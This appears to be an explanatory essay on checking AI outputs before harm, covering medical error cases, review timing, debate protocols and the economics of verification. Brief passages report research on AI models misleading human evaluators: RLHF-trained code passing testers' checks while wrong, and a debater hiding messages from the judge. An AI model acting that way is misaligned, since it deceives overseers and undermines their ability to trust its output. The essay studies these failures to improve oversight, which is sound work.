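# Whether an AI system's output can be verified before it causes harm, and who should check it

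## What it takes to catch an error before it does harm

Verifying an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a contract clause or a piece of software, means checking it before anyone relies on it. Most such outputs now come from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in reply to a request. Their prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, so organisations that use them often add some form of review before the output is used. That review prevents harm only if it finds the serious errors early enough.

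A drug recommendation from an early test shows why errors can be hard to catch. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from the autumn of 2023 in which four language models were given written cases of intensive-care patients and asked for a medication list for each. For a patient with raised pressure inside the skull, one model's list included 250 mL of 23.4% saline, a highly concentrated salt solution, as a single rapid dose. Clinicians typically give about 30 mL. The drug suits the condition and the order looks normal except for the volume, which is about eight times too large. The models are several generations old and their error rates are no guide to current systems, but any current system could make this kind of error.

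Someone could stop that dose only if a standard for the usual dose existed and they knew it or looked it up. They would also have to recognise that 250 mL is a dangerous departure from it, and reach the bedside before the infusion starts, with the authority to halt it.

### What verifiability means

Verifiability is how well a given reviewer can tell a correct output from an incorrect one with the evidence and time available. The reviewer may be the user, a specialist, another AI system, a program or an outside auditor. Plausibility is how correct an output seems to a reader who has not checked it against anything else. The saline order is plausible to almost everyone outside critical care, but a pharmacist with a dosing reference can refute it in a minute.

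An error can also go uncaught when a confident answer reaches a reader who has nothing to check it against. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that tests medical devices, gives an example. ECRI asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place the return electrode of an electrosurgical device over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot answered that the placement was appropriate. A team that followed this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

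Average accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are right, and it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. A rater who accepts every answer without reading it is also right 90% of the time, but catches no errors. To remove this advantage, the researchers sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing the model's justification. They then measure how often raters judge correctly after seeing the justification in each group and average the four results with equal weight, so a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as chance.

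Across seven models and five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge, the most accurate models tended to rank among the lowest on that measure of how easily answers can be checked. The raters were small language models standing in for people, so the result is only suggestive for human readers. A figure in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that accuracy is not a reliable guide to how much checking a system needs. In a test called READY, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working on their own, but one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to meet the same reliability target.

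A system's stated confidence does not show which of its answers are wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such a system attaches "90% sure" to ten answers, about one of them is wrong, and the reader still cannot tell which. The number can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it does not show what the mistake is. Zhu and colleagues tested justifications whose wording matched the model's confidence, and the change did not help raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

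### Four conditions

A reviewer can stop a serious error only if these four conditions hold together:

1. The error leaves a sign that some evidence would show.
2. The reviewer can get that evidence.
3. The reviewer can interpret it.
4. The reviewer has the time and the authority to stop the output.

The saline order obviously conflicts with any dosing reference. Some errors, such as a wrong forecast of next year's sales, don't yet conflict with anything a reviewer can consult. Others leave evidence that a reviewer of the final text will not see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is usually the case with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages. It says people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, so they have to supervise it while it runs.

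To catch an error, a reviewer usually needs independent evidence, which is information about the case that the AI system under review did not produce, select or summarise. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's treatment plan against a patient summary that the same system wrote. If the summary leaves out a kidney disease, the plan and the summary will agree even though both are wrong, so the doctor needs to check the plan against the patient's chart.

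People can have evidence of an error and still be unable to interpret it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His first blood tests contained signs of the bromide: a chloride level of 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range, and a negative anion gap, an unusual result in the balance of charged particles in the blood. But the hospital's assay registers large amounts of bromide as chloride, so the tests appeared to show too much chloride. The doctors reached the right diagnosis only after working through the possibilities with poison-control specialists.

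It is easy to give reviewers authority on paper that they cannot use in practice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, distinguish real power to intervene from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely disregards the reviewer's objections. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, describes a more common version, in which a reviewer may reject any output but lacks the time to do so because the employer expects several hundred decisions by the end of the day.

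Researchers on human oversight have drawn up similar lists. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the cues of a failure are available in time, whether the overseer detects and interprets them, and whether the overseer is able to act and has a workable intervention. Sterz and colleagues require causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive during a dull task, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. The four conditions above make it possible to catch an error, but they don't cover self-control or intentions. A bored or indifferent reviewer who meets all four will still let errors through, and only a count of catches and misses shows how many.

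### The timing condition

The demand for enough time has an exact form. Call the moment after which finding the error no longer prevents the damage the harm deadline. Review can prevent the damage only if

**waiting time + review time + correction time < time to the harm deadline**

where the time to the harm deadline counts from the moment the output appears. Waiting time runs from that same moment until the reviewer begins, review time from there until the reviewer reaches a verdict, and correction time from the verdict until the correction takes effect.

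Suppose a nurse will start the saline infusion 20 minutes after the order appears. The order waits 10 minutes in the pharmacist's queue, the pharmacist takes 3 minutes to find the error, and reaching the ward to cancel takes another 4. The order is cancelled after 17 minutes, before the infusion starts, and the patient is safe. On a busier night, the order waits 15 minutes. The pharmacist finds the error by the same method and just as quickly, but the cancellation reaches the ward after 22 minutes, 2 minutes after the infusion has started.

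In this example the outcome depends on the wait, although most discussion of review concerns the pharmacist's three minutes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) accounts for waiting in its list of what makes timely intervention possible: how long the system takes to have a significant effect, how observable its workings are, how much attention operators give it, and how easily they can correct a failure. For systems that nobody watches regularly, the paper records the interval between check-ups instead. That interval limits how soon review can catch an error. A hospital that audits its AI-written orders once a week will look at each order an average of three and a half days after it is written. That is too late to stop a dose due in 20 minutes, though the audit can still lead to a repair of the system that protects later patients.

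Some harm builds up gradually, so the deadline for catching an error is not always a single moment. The man with bromide poisoning took in a little more each day, and his symptoms receded after he stopped and received treatment. A warning in the first week would have prevented more damage than one in the twelfth, so anyone setting a deadline for such harm has to specify which damage it is meant to prevent. People can also move a deadline, for instance by holding an order until someone has signed it.

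### Why the text alone does not settle it

Whether people can verify an output depends partly on what they know about the user, as the bromide case shows. The man had read that bromide can take the place of chloride. The case report suggests that the passage was probably about other uses, such as cleaning, but his conversation log is not available, so nobody can know the exact words. A sentence to that effect may be correct for someone mixing a cleaning product and dangerous for someone seasoning food, and a reviewer who sees only the sentence cannot tell which reader it is for.

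Reviewers with the same training can also reach different verdicts. In the intensive-care study, seven critical-care pharmacists independently reviewed every medication list. For one model, GPT-3.5, at least one pharmacist reported a life-threatening recommendation in each of the seven cases, but only 19 of the 49 individual reviews reported one. Chase and colleagues let each pharmacist decide what "life-threatening" meant, so part of this disagreement is about how serious an error was, not whether the pharmacist noticed it. Even so, in a hospital with one pharmacist on duty, whether some of these lists prompted a warning would have depended on who was working.

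Programs and AI systems have other limits as reviewers. A program needs a specification, a written statement of what a correct output must satisfy. Given the rule "no single dose of 23.4% saline above 30 mL", a program would instantly block every order that breaks it, but would pass any mistake the rule does not cover. A second AI system needs no such rule, but it may have learned from much the same text as the system it checks. The two may then have shared errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Two colleagues who trained in the same department can also share errors.

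So whether an output can be verified in time depends on the output itself, the reviewer, the evidence and the deadline. An order that names the reference for its dose is quicker to check, which may allow the pharmacist to meet the deadline. A hospital can also make the same order verifiable without rewording it, by giving the pharmacist the chart or by shortening the queue.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

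An output can contain something wrong, like the saline dose (an error of commission), or leave out something necessary (an error of omission), and the two call for different checks. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), which scored AI advice on specialist medical questions, gives the examples of recommending a medication that is dangerous for the patient and failing to order a critical diagnostic test. A reviewer can check a stated dose by looking it up, but to notice a missing test, the reviewer has to work out separately what a complete answer would contain. As Wu and colleagues put it, a trusted answer that is incomplete "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors they found.

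Two rates describe how well a reviewer detects errors. The catch rate is the share of erroneous outputs the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the reviewer flags. Both are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate, but the flags don't distinguish errors from correct outputs.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain a serious error, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

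| | Serious error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Reviewer accepts it | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 30 errors and misses 10. Those 10 are cases of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI output. The reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 correct outputs, which adds 48 false alarms. Only 30 of the 78 flags, or 38%, are right.

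If one in five of the reviewer's 30 catches comes too late to prevent harm, the reviewer has stopped only 24 of the 40 errors, and a catch rate of 75% becomes a prevention rate of 60%. False alarms add to the delay. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, the reviewer's colleagues spend 13 hours on the batch, 8 of them on outputs with no errors, while the real errors wait in the same queue.

The table also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of review. This reviewer judges 942 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, but someone who accepted all of them unread would judge 960 correctly and stop no errors. The flags also become less reliable as the AI system improves. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 contained a serious error and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, about one flag in eight would be right, and colleagues who had learned to expect false alarms might well start to ignore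 the flags.

Real records seldom contain the numbers this calculation needs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice during the visit. Physicians on the study's panel judged that 99% of the responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, and that 115 contained harmful advice. Clinic staff followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48, and follow-up found no patient harmed by it.

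The 42% catch rate suggested by those 48 cases may be too high, because the staff made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations, whether its advice was good or bad. In some of the 48 cases they may have recognised a dangerous recommendation, and in others they may simply have ignored the tool, but the clinics' records only show whether they adopted its advice.

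## Theory: when checking is easier than producing

A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose in a minute, but writing the whole treatment plan takes far longer. Organisations that review AI output rely on this difference, because they would save little by using an AI system if checking an answer took as much work as producing it. Computer science gives good reasons to expect checking to be easier in many tasks, but it also has proofs that in some tasks checking is no easier.

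### Multiplying two numbers and finding them

Someone can factor 8,633 by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and will succeed at the 24th attempt, with 89. Checking the answer "89 × 97" takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers get longer. For a 20-digit number, the same search may have to run through divisors up to ten billion, while multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes about 100 single-digit multiplications. Faster ways of factoring exist, but nobody has published one that is practical on ordinary computers for every number of many hundreds of digits.

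Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a witness, that an efficient procedure can check. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and 89 is a witness. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the witness and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains questions outside P. If so, some answers are easier to check than to find.

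*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) draws the parallel with AI, where a person may be unable to show a robot how to do a backflip but can still judge whether it has done one.

The definition of NP guarantees a short check only when the answer is "yes". If some hospital roster satisfies every rule, a planner can prove it by handing that roster over. If the planner reports that no such roster exists, there may be no short proof, and a manager who doubts the report might have to repeat the search.

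### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei calls the general pattern "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Engineers need years to write the software behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Wei lists five properties of tasks that are easy to verify:

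1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei drew up the list to explain which tasks AI systems learn fastest. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and developers adjust the system towards the attempts that score well. A quick and reliable check provides those scores. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task.

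Some of these properties matter much more than others to someone reviewing a single finished output. A pharmacist who must accept or stop one order does not need a ranking, but a noisy check could lead to a patient's death. If Wei's law is right, AI systems will improve fastest on tasks that people can already check, and most of the errors left for reviewers will be in tasks where checks are slow or experts disagree.

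Wei also gives cases where checking is not easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post, adds translation and extracting data from documents. If an AI system reads a million PDF files and reports one number from a particular table in each, a person verifying a number has to open the file, find the table and read it, which repeats the original task.

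People can often make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. A dosing reference does the same for drug orders, since its compilers did the slow work once and pharmacists save time on every order. The system can also help by giving the page and row of each number it took from a PDF. The reviewer then wouldn't have to search for the numbers, but would still have to check whether a corrected version of the table appears later in the file.

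### Whether these examples are typical

Sudoku and factoring may make checking look easier than it usually is. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so examples from NP have already been selected for easy checking. Everyday experience may have the same bias, because people prefer to delegate work that they can judge. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI products were for chat, images and short code, where a user can verify the output in seconds.

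Checking can also be harder than producing, as a variant of the factoring example shows. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes, hands over only the product, and claims that it is the product of exactly two primes. Producing the number took one multiplication, but a reviewer who has only the product may have to factor it. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the reviewer only has to multiply them and run a quick test on each to check that it is prime. The difficulty of checking the same claim therefore depends on the evidence that comes with it.

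A reviewer with the authority to reject work can demand a version that is easy to check. Someone who asked for a pile of sand more than six inches high, and can't tell whether the one they received is tall enough, can ask for more sand instead of a better ruler. Many websites do the same with what their users write. It is hard to work out whether raw web code is harmless, so these sites accept only a simple formatting language in which users can't write harmful code. This works well when a checkable version exists and the producer doesn't want to deceive the reviewer. A producer who does can aim for an output that looks obviously fine, so asking for one that looks even more obviously fine gives little protection.

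The two sides also disagree about how much a reviewer has to catch. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less time than writing one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. But journals and auditors don't expect to catch everything, and hardly anyone would agree to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Defenders of delegation reply that hardly anyone would write papers under that threat either, and that a fair chance of detection is enough to make delegated work useful. Whether it is enough depends on the harm. A fair chance of being caught may deter an accountant who fears prison, but it doesn't protect a patient whose faulty medication order the pharmacist missed.

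### One counterexample against every possible input

Checking is hardest when a claim covers every possible case, such as "this program is safe on every input". One input that makes the program do something dangerous refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input. But a passed test shows only that the program is safe on the input tested. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. If the input can be any length, no finite set of tests covers every case.

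Passed tests still provide evidence about ordinary use. If a program passes on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such inputs. But this doesn't protect against a fault that someone hides on purpose. If the program misbehaves only on a single secret pair of numbers, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the fault, and an attacker who knows the pair can trigger it at any time.

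A proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing each one. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Proofs about programs work the same way, although they show only that the program meets its specification.

No procedure can supply such a guarantee for every program, even for a property as simple as whether the program ever stops (the halting problem). Suppose a program called CHECK could read any program and always report correctly whether it will stop. Someone could then write a program called CONTRARY that runs CHECK on CONTRARY's own text, then runs for ever if the report is "stops" and stops if the report is "runs for ever". Either report would be wrong, so CHECK cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones that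 have the same answer for all programs.

The theorem rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, but many programs are easy to judge. A program with no loops and no calls to itself will stop. A reviewer can approve such programs and send back everything else, though this means rejecting many that would also have stopped. In the terms used for the pharmacist, the reviewer avoids missed errors by accepting a high false alarm rate.

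Many claims about AI output implicitly cover every case. "This summary leaves out nothing important" is a claim about every sentence of the source, and "this contract contains no clause that hurts the client" is a claim about every clause in every possible situation. This is one reason errors of omission are hard to find.

An obvious remedy is to have someone else, perhaps another AI system, search for the counterexample. Confirming a security hole that someone has pointed out is usually much easier than finding it. Programmers who have studied contest entries designed to hide malicious behaviour report that even laypeople can often recognise the trick once they see where it is. Sceptics answer that people would rarely notice tricks that nobody can explain to them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such tricks don't exist. Running the attack can settle a dispute over a particular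 hole, but, as the sceptics also point out, finding and fixing one hole after another never shows that none are left.

### How a debate extends what a judge can check

In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that may give false answers. The checker chooses questions that a prover defending a false claim would find hard to answer consistently. Debate adds a second prover who challenges the first. In the version Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

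Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose that the first debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge asks her to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two parts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong, and the second debater, Bob, points to it. They repeat this with the disputed half until one number is left:

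| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 98–99, 0 in 100 |
| 98–99 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 98, 1 in 99 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | none: the judge checks |

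The judge has checked seven additions and now has to test only the number 99. It equals 9 × 11, so Alice loses. The judge never had to know the true counts. For a range up to a billion, the debate would need only about 30 splits. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

Debate goes beyond NP because the second debater lets the judge check a claim about every possible reply. In NP, the answer is "yes" if some witness passes the check. With Bob present, it is "yes" if Alice can make a statement that survives every reply Bob could give. The judge needs to hear only one reply, provided Bob always picks his best one. Irving and colleagues show that longer debates with perfect play allow an efficient judge to settle every question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer using an amount of memory that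 grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps. The halting problem lies outside PSPACE, so debate doesn't solve it.

The judge in a debate may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for that step, and the two values that went into it. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits (yes-or-no digits), 20 to identify the step and 3 to check it.

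### What the debate result assumes

These proofs assume that the debaters play perfectly. If Bob cannot find the false step, Alice's false claim stands, and Irving and colleagues warn that this may happen when Alice is much stronger than Bob. Their original scheme could also require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement. In its protocols the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for systems whose steps involve chance.

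Even so, debate can require far more human judgements than people could provide. In the version for steps that involve chance, Alice reports the probability of each outcome, and if Bob disputes one, the judge estimates it by repeated sampling. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the rules and gives the number of samples as 192 × d² × log₂ 100, where d is 150 times K, a number that limits how far small shifts in individual judgements can move the final answer. Even if K is only 1, one dispute takes more than 28 million samples. The point of the theorem is that this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but when the disputed step is a human judgement, each sample is a fresh judgement, and no hospital could collect that many about one step.

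The judge also has to get the last step right. Whether 99 is prime has a definite answer that anyone can work out, but the last step in a dispute about a treatment may be deciding whether a symptom is "mild", or may depend on a concept the judge has never met. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may stick to what they already believe, and that a debate following a single line of argument may work badly when the conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. They tested debate with a program as judge, which classified handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but this is only weak evidence about how human judges would handle arguments in words.

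Debate also assumes that the judge has independent evidence about the world. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, if the patient's chart is missing or false, two AI systems can argue about her kidneys indefinitely without helping the judge decide who is right.

A debate can affect the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct. The rules tolerate small inaccuracies in the probabilities Alice reports, because the judge's estimates are approximate. Holland and colleagues show that she can use this tolerance to pass on information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which leaves less room for such messages but requires more work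 from the judge.

### When production gets cheaper than checking

The theory of debate asks what a judge could check in principle, while Catalini and colleagues ask what a business would pay to check. In their economic model, a firm automates a task when the AI system's cost falls below the human wage. It can afford to have a person verify the result only if the cost of verification is below a budget B, the most it is willing to pay for safety. They write the cost of verifying a task as

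**cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience**

The feedback delay is the time until the outcome is known, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Experience is the reviewer's accumulated expertise, which lets them foresee an outcome without waiting for it.

More computing power lowers the cost of automation but doesn't change this formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can afford to verify 40% of all tasks, spread evenly across those that are easy and hard to automate. When AI can cheaply do half of all tasks, 20% are both automated and affordable to verify, and 30% are automated but too expensive to verify. When AI can cheaply do every task, the shares are 40% and 60%. Checked work can then grow only if checking capacity does. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk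 zone". They expect firms to use AI there anyway if others bear much of the cost of failure.

How bad this gets depends on whether checking capacity is fixed. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person takes to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The paper's model uses the weaker assumption that total human time is fixed. People divide that time between routine work, education and practice, and work that resists measurement, including checking. If AI takes over routine work, people can spend the freed hours on checking. Someone who now spends a tenth of their working time on it could spend half, a fivefold increase. That person could never increase it more than tenfold, but the volume of AI output has no such limit.

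In Catalini and colleagues' model, an hour of checking can also become more productive through better monitoring tools, which shorten the feedback delay, and through simulated practice, which builds experience. Liability rules can raise the budget by making firms pay for the harm they cause. With a dosing reference, the pharmacist can check a dose in a minute, even though its effect on the patient may take hours to appear. The formula treats checking as harder when feedback is delayed, unless tools or experience shorten the delay, so it will overstate the difficulty wherever independent evidence is already easy to get.

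The capacity to check can shrink as well. In a simplified version of the model, experience settles at the time spent on routine work plus the time spent on simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. With 0.4 for routine work, 0.1 for simulated practice and a fade rate of 0.1, experience settles at 5. If automation cuts routine work to 0.1 and nothing replaces it, experience falls to 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because junior staff no longer do the work that would have taught them to review. More simulated practice could restore the old level of experience, but experts also become more expensive. If a reviewer's experience doubles and their wage triples, each check costs 50% more.

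Part of the claim that human checking stays expensive is true by definition. In the model, a check that a program can perform, such as a software test, counts as production rather than human verification. "Verification" therefore covers only the checks that nobody has yet automated, which are bound to look slow. The model can't be used to show that this remainder will stay large, and Wei's answer keys and test suites are ways to shrink it. A debate that reduced a million-step argument to one step would also shrink it, if the debate's assumptions held.

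Firms can also check just a sample of their outputs, which Catalini and colleagues regard as inevitable once output outgrows the supply of experts. A firm that checks a random 5% of its outputs before release can expect to stop about 5% of isolated errors. Sampling works much better against recurring faults, because a few examples may be enough for the firm to repair the system.

The cheapest way to expand capacity is to have a second AI system do the checking. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that the researchers call this a "tempting shortcut". *LLM’s Verification Problem* says it's unclear how much credibility a second model adds if verifying a task is almost as hard as doing it. That depends heavily on whether the two systems make the same errors. Suppose that a system gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and that an equally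 accurate second system answers them afresh and flags every disagreement. If their errors are independent, the second system will on average catch 90 of the 100 errors and raise 90 false alarms. If both systems are wrong on the same questions, it will catch none, and their complete agreement will make the answers look correct. Catalini and colleagues build a large penalty for shared errors into their equations, but they assume its size rather than measure it.

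## Experiments with lay readers: whether explanations and sources expose errors

The easiest reviewer to find is the person who asked the question. AI systems usually give that person an explanation along with the answer, and sometimes links to sources. An explanation could make a hard check easy, as the two primes do in the factoring example, or it could make a wrong answer more plausible.

*In Search of Verifiability*, a 2024 paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that people who use an AI system's explanations rarely make better decisions than they or the system would alone, because few explanations let them verify the answer. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. But a paragraph on why a drug suits a patient usually doesn't let readers verify the recommendation, because they would need to know whether each statement in it is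 true. Later experiments mostly support the argument, though some also found ways to make wrong answers easier to spot.

### The balanced measure

The score that Zhu and colleagues use to measure how well explanations help, balanced verifiability, has this form:

**v_bal = (a + b + c + d) ÷ 4**

Each letter is the share of correct verdicts after reading the explanation, within one group of answers:

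- a: right answers that the rater had accepted without the explanation
- b: right answers that the rater had rejected
- c: wrong answers that the rater had accepted
- d: wrong answers that the rater had rejected

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. One rater accepts every answer that comes with an explanation, and another reads the explanations critically:

| Group | Answers | Correct verdicts, accepts everything | Correct verdicts, reads critically |
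|---|---|---|---|
| a: right, accepted before | 80 | 80 (1.00) | 78 (0.975) |
| b: right, rejected before | 10 | 10 (1.00) | 7 (0.70) |
| c: wrong, accepted before | 6 | 0 (0.00) | 3 (0.50) |
| d: wrong, rejected before | 4 | 0 (0.00) | 4 (1.00) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 100 | 90% | 92% |
| v_bal | | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The two raters have almost the same ordinary accuracy but very different scores on the balanced measure, which gives the six answers in group c as much weight as the 80 in group a. But small groups make the balanced score unstable. One more mistake on the four answers in group d would lower the critical rater's score by 0.06.

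Zhu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: school word problems, competition mathematics, two collections of academic exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which focuses on questions that models tend to answer confidently but incorrectly.

To find out whether their three AI raters behaved like people, the researchers recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight answers to competition problems without an explanation and eight others with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. With 152 judgements of each kind, the gap is about four judgements, which is no evidence that explanations do harm. The result suggests that explanations add little for people who can already work the problems.

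The AI raters agreed with the students moderately well, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but at that level people and AI raters could still often respond differently to the same explanation. Both groups also judged short questions with definite answers, unlike most of what people ask an AI system to write.

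### What training does to wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through their training. Developers train a base model on general text, then on examples of good answers, and then on pairs of answers to make it favour the kind that people or other models prefer. Tulu's accuracy on school word problems rose from 32% to 88% during training. Its balanced score rose from 0.737 to 0.854 after training on example answers, fell to 0.823 after preference training, and was 0.839 in the released model.

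The researchers conclude that training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse, but their detailed results are more favourable. These cover both models on four benchmarks, and in all eight cases the released model has a higher balanced score than the base model, by 0.05 to 0.13. Most of that gain comes from raters more often accepting a right answer they had first rejected.

In all eight cases, raters who had at first rejected a wrong answer were more likely to accept it after reading the released model's explanation than after reading the base model's. On Tulu's school problems, raters who had at first accepted a wrong answer corrected themselves 71.7% of the time with explanations from the model before preference training and 60.2% with explanations from the model after it. The rate rose again to 65.6% with the released model. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes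 bad reasoning read more smoothly, hiding signs of mistakes. But as a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are also likely to be harder, and raters would find those mistakes harder to spot however they were explained.

The comparison of seven models has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 got only three of the 200 competition problems wrong, far too few to show how well raters detect its errors. The academic questions give better evidence. Grok-4 got about 57 of 200 wrong on MMLU, one of the two exam collections, and raters who had first accepted one of those wrong answers corrected themselves only 7% of the time. For the much weaker OLMo2-7B, the figure was 48%. Llama4-Maverick is one exception to this pattern, since it solved 90% of the competition problems and also had the best balanced score on them.

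When developers train a model on human ratings, they reward whatever the raters believe is correct, which can include convincing mistakes. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing how accurately people judged a model's outputs before and after such training. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the human evaluators had written themselves. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

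Nobody had trained those models to deceive. Wen and colleagues contrast them with models that researchers make misleading on purpose, and warn that a method for detecting deliberate deception may not work on the kind that ordinary training produces. The drop that Zhu and colleagues found after preference training is also consistent with ordinary training producing misleading answers, but the drop was partial and measured with AI raters. Together with the higher balanced scores, it suggests that training can make right answers easier to confirm and some wrong ones harder to catch.

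Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. In prover-verifier training, one model (the prover) writes solutions, another (the verifier) judges them, and developers reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) in which reasoning that became easier for the verifier to check also became easier for people to check. This training can make solutions somewhat less accurate, an effect that Kim and Lee (2026) call a "legibility tax" and try to reduce.

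### Readers who cannot solve the problem

Most people who consult an AI system can't work out the answer themselves, as those students could. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation with problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school and knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, when four were right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

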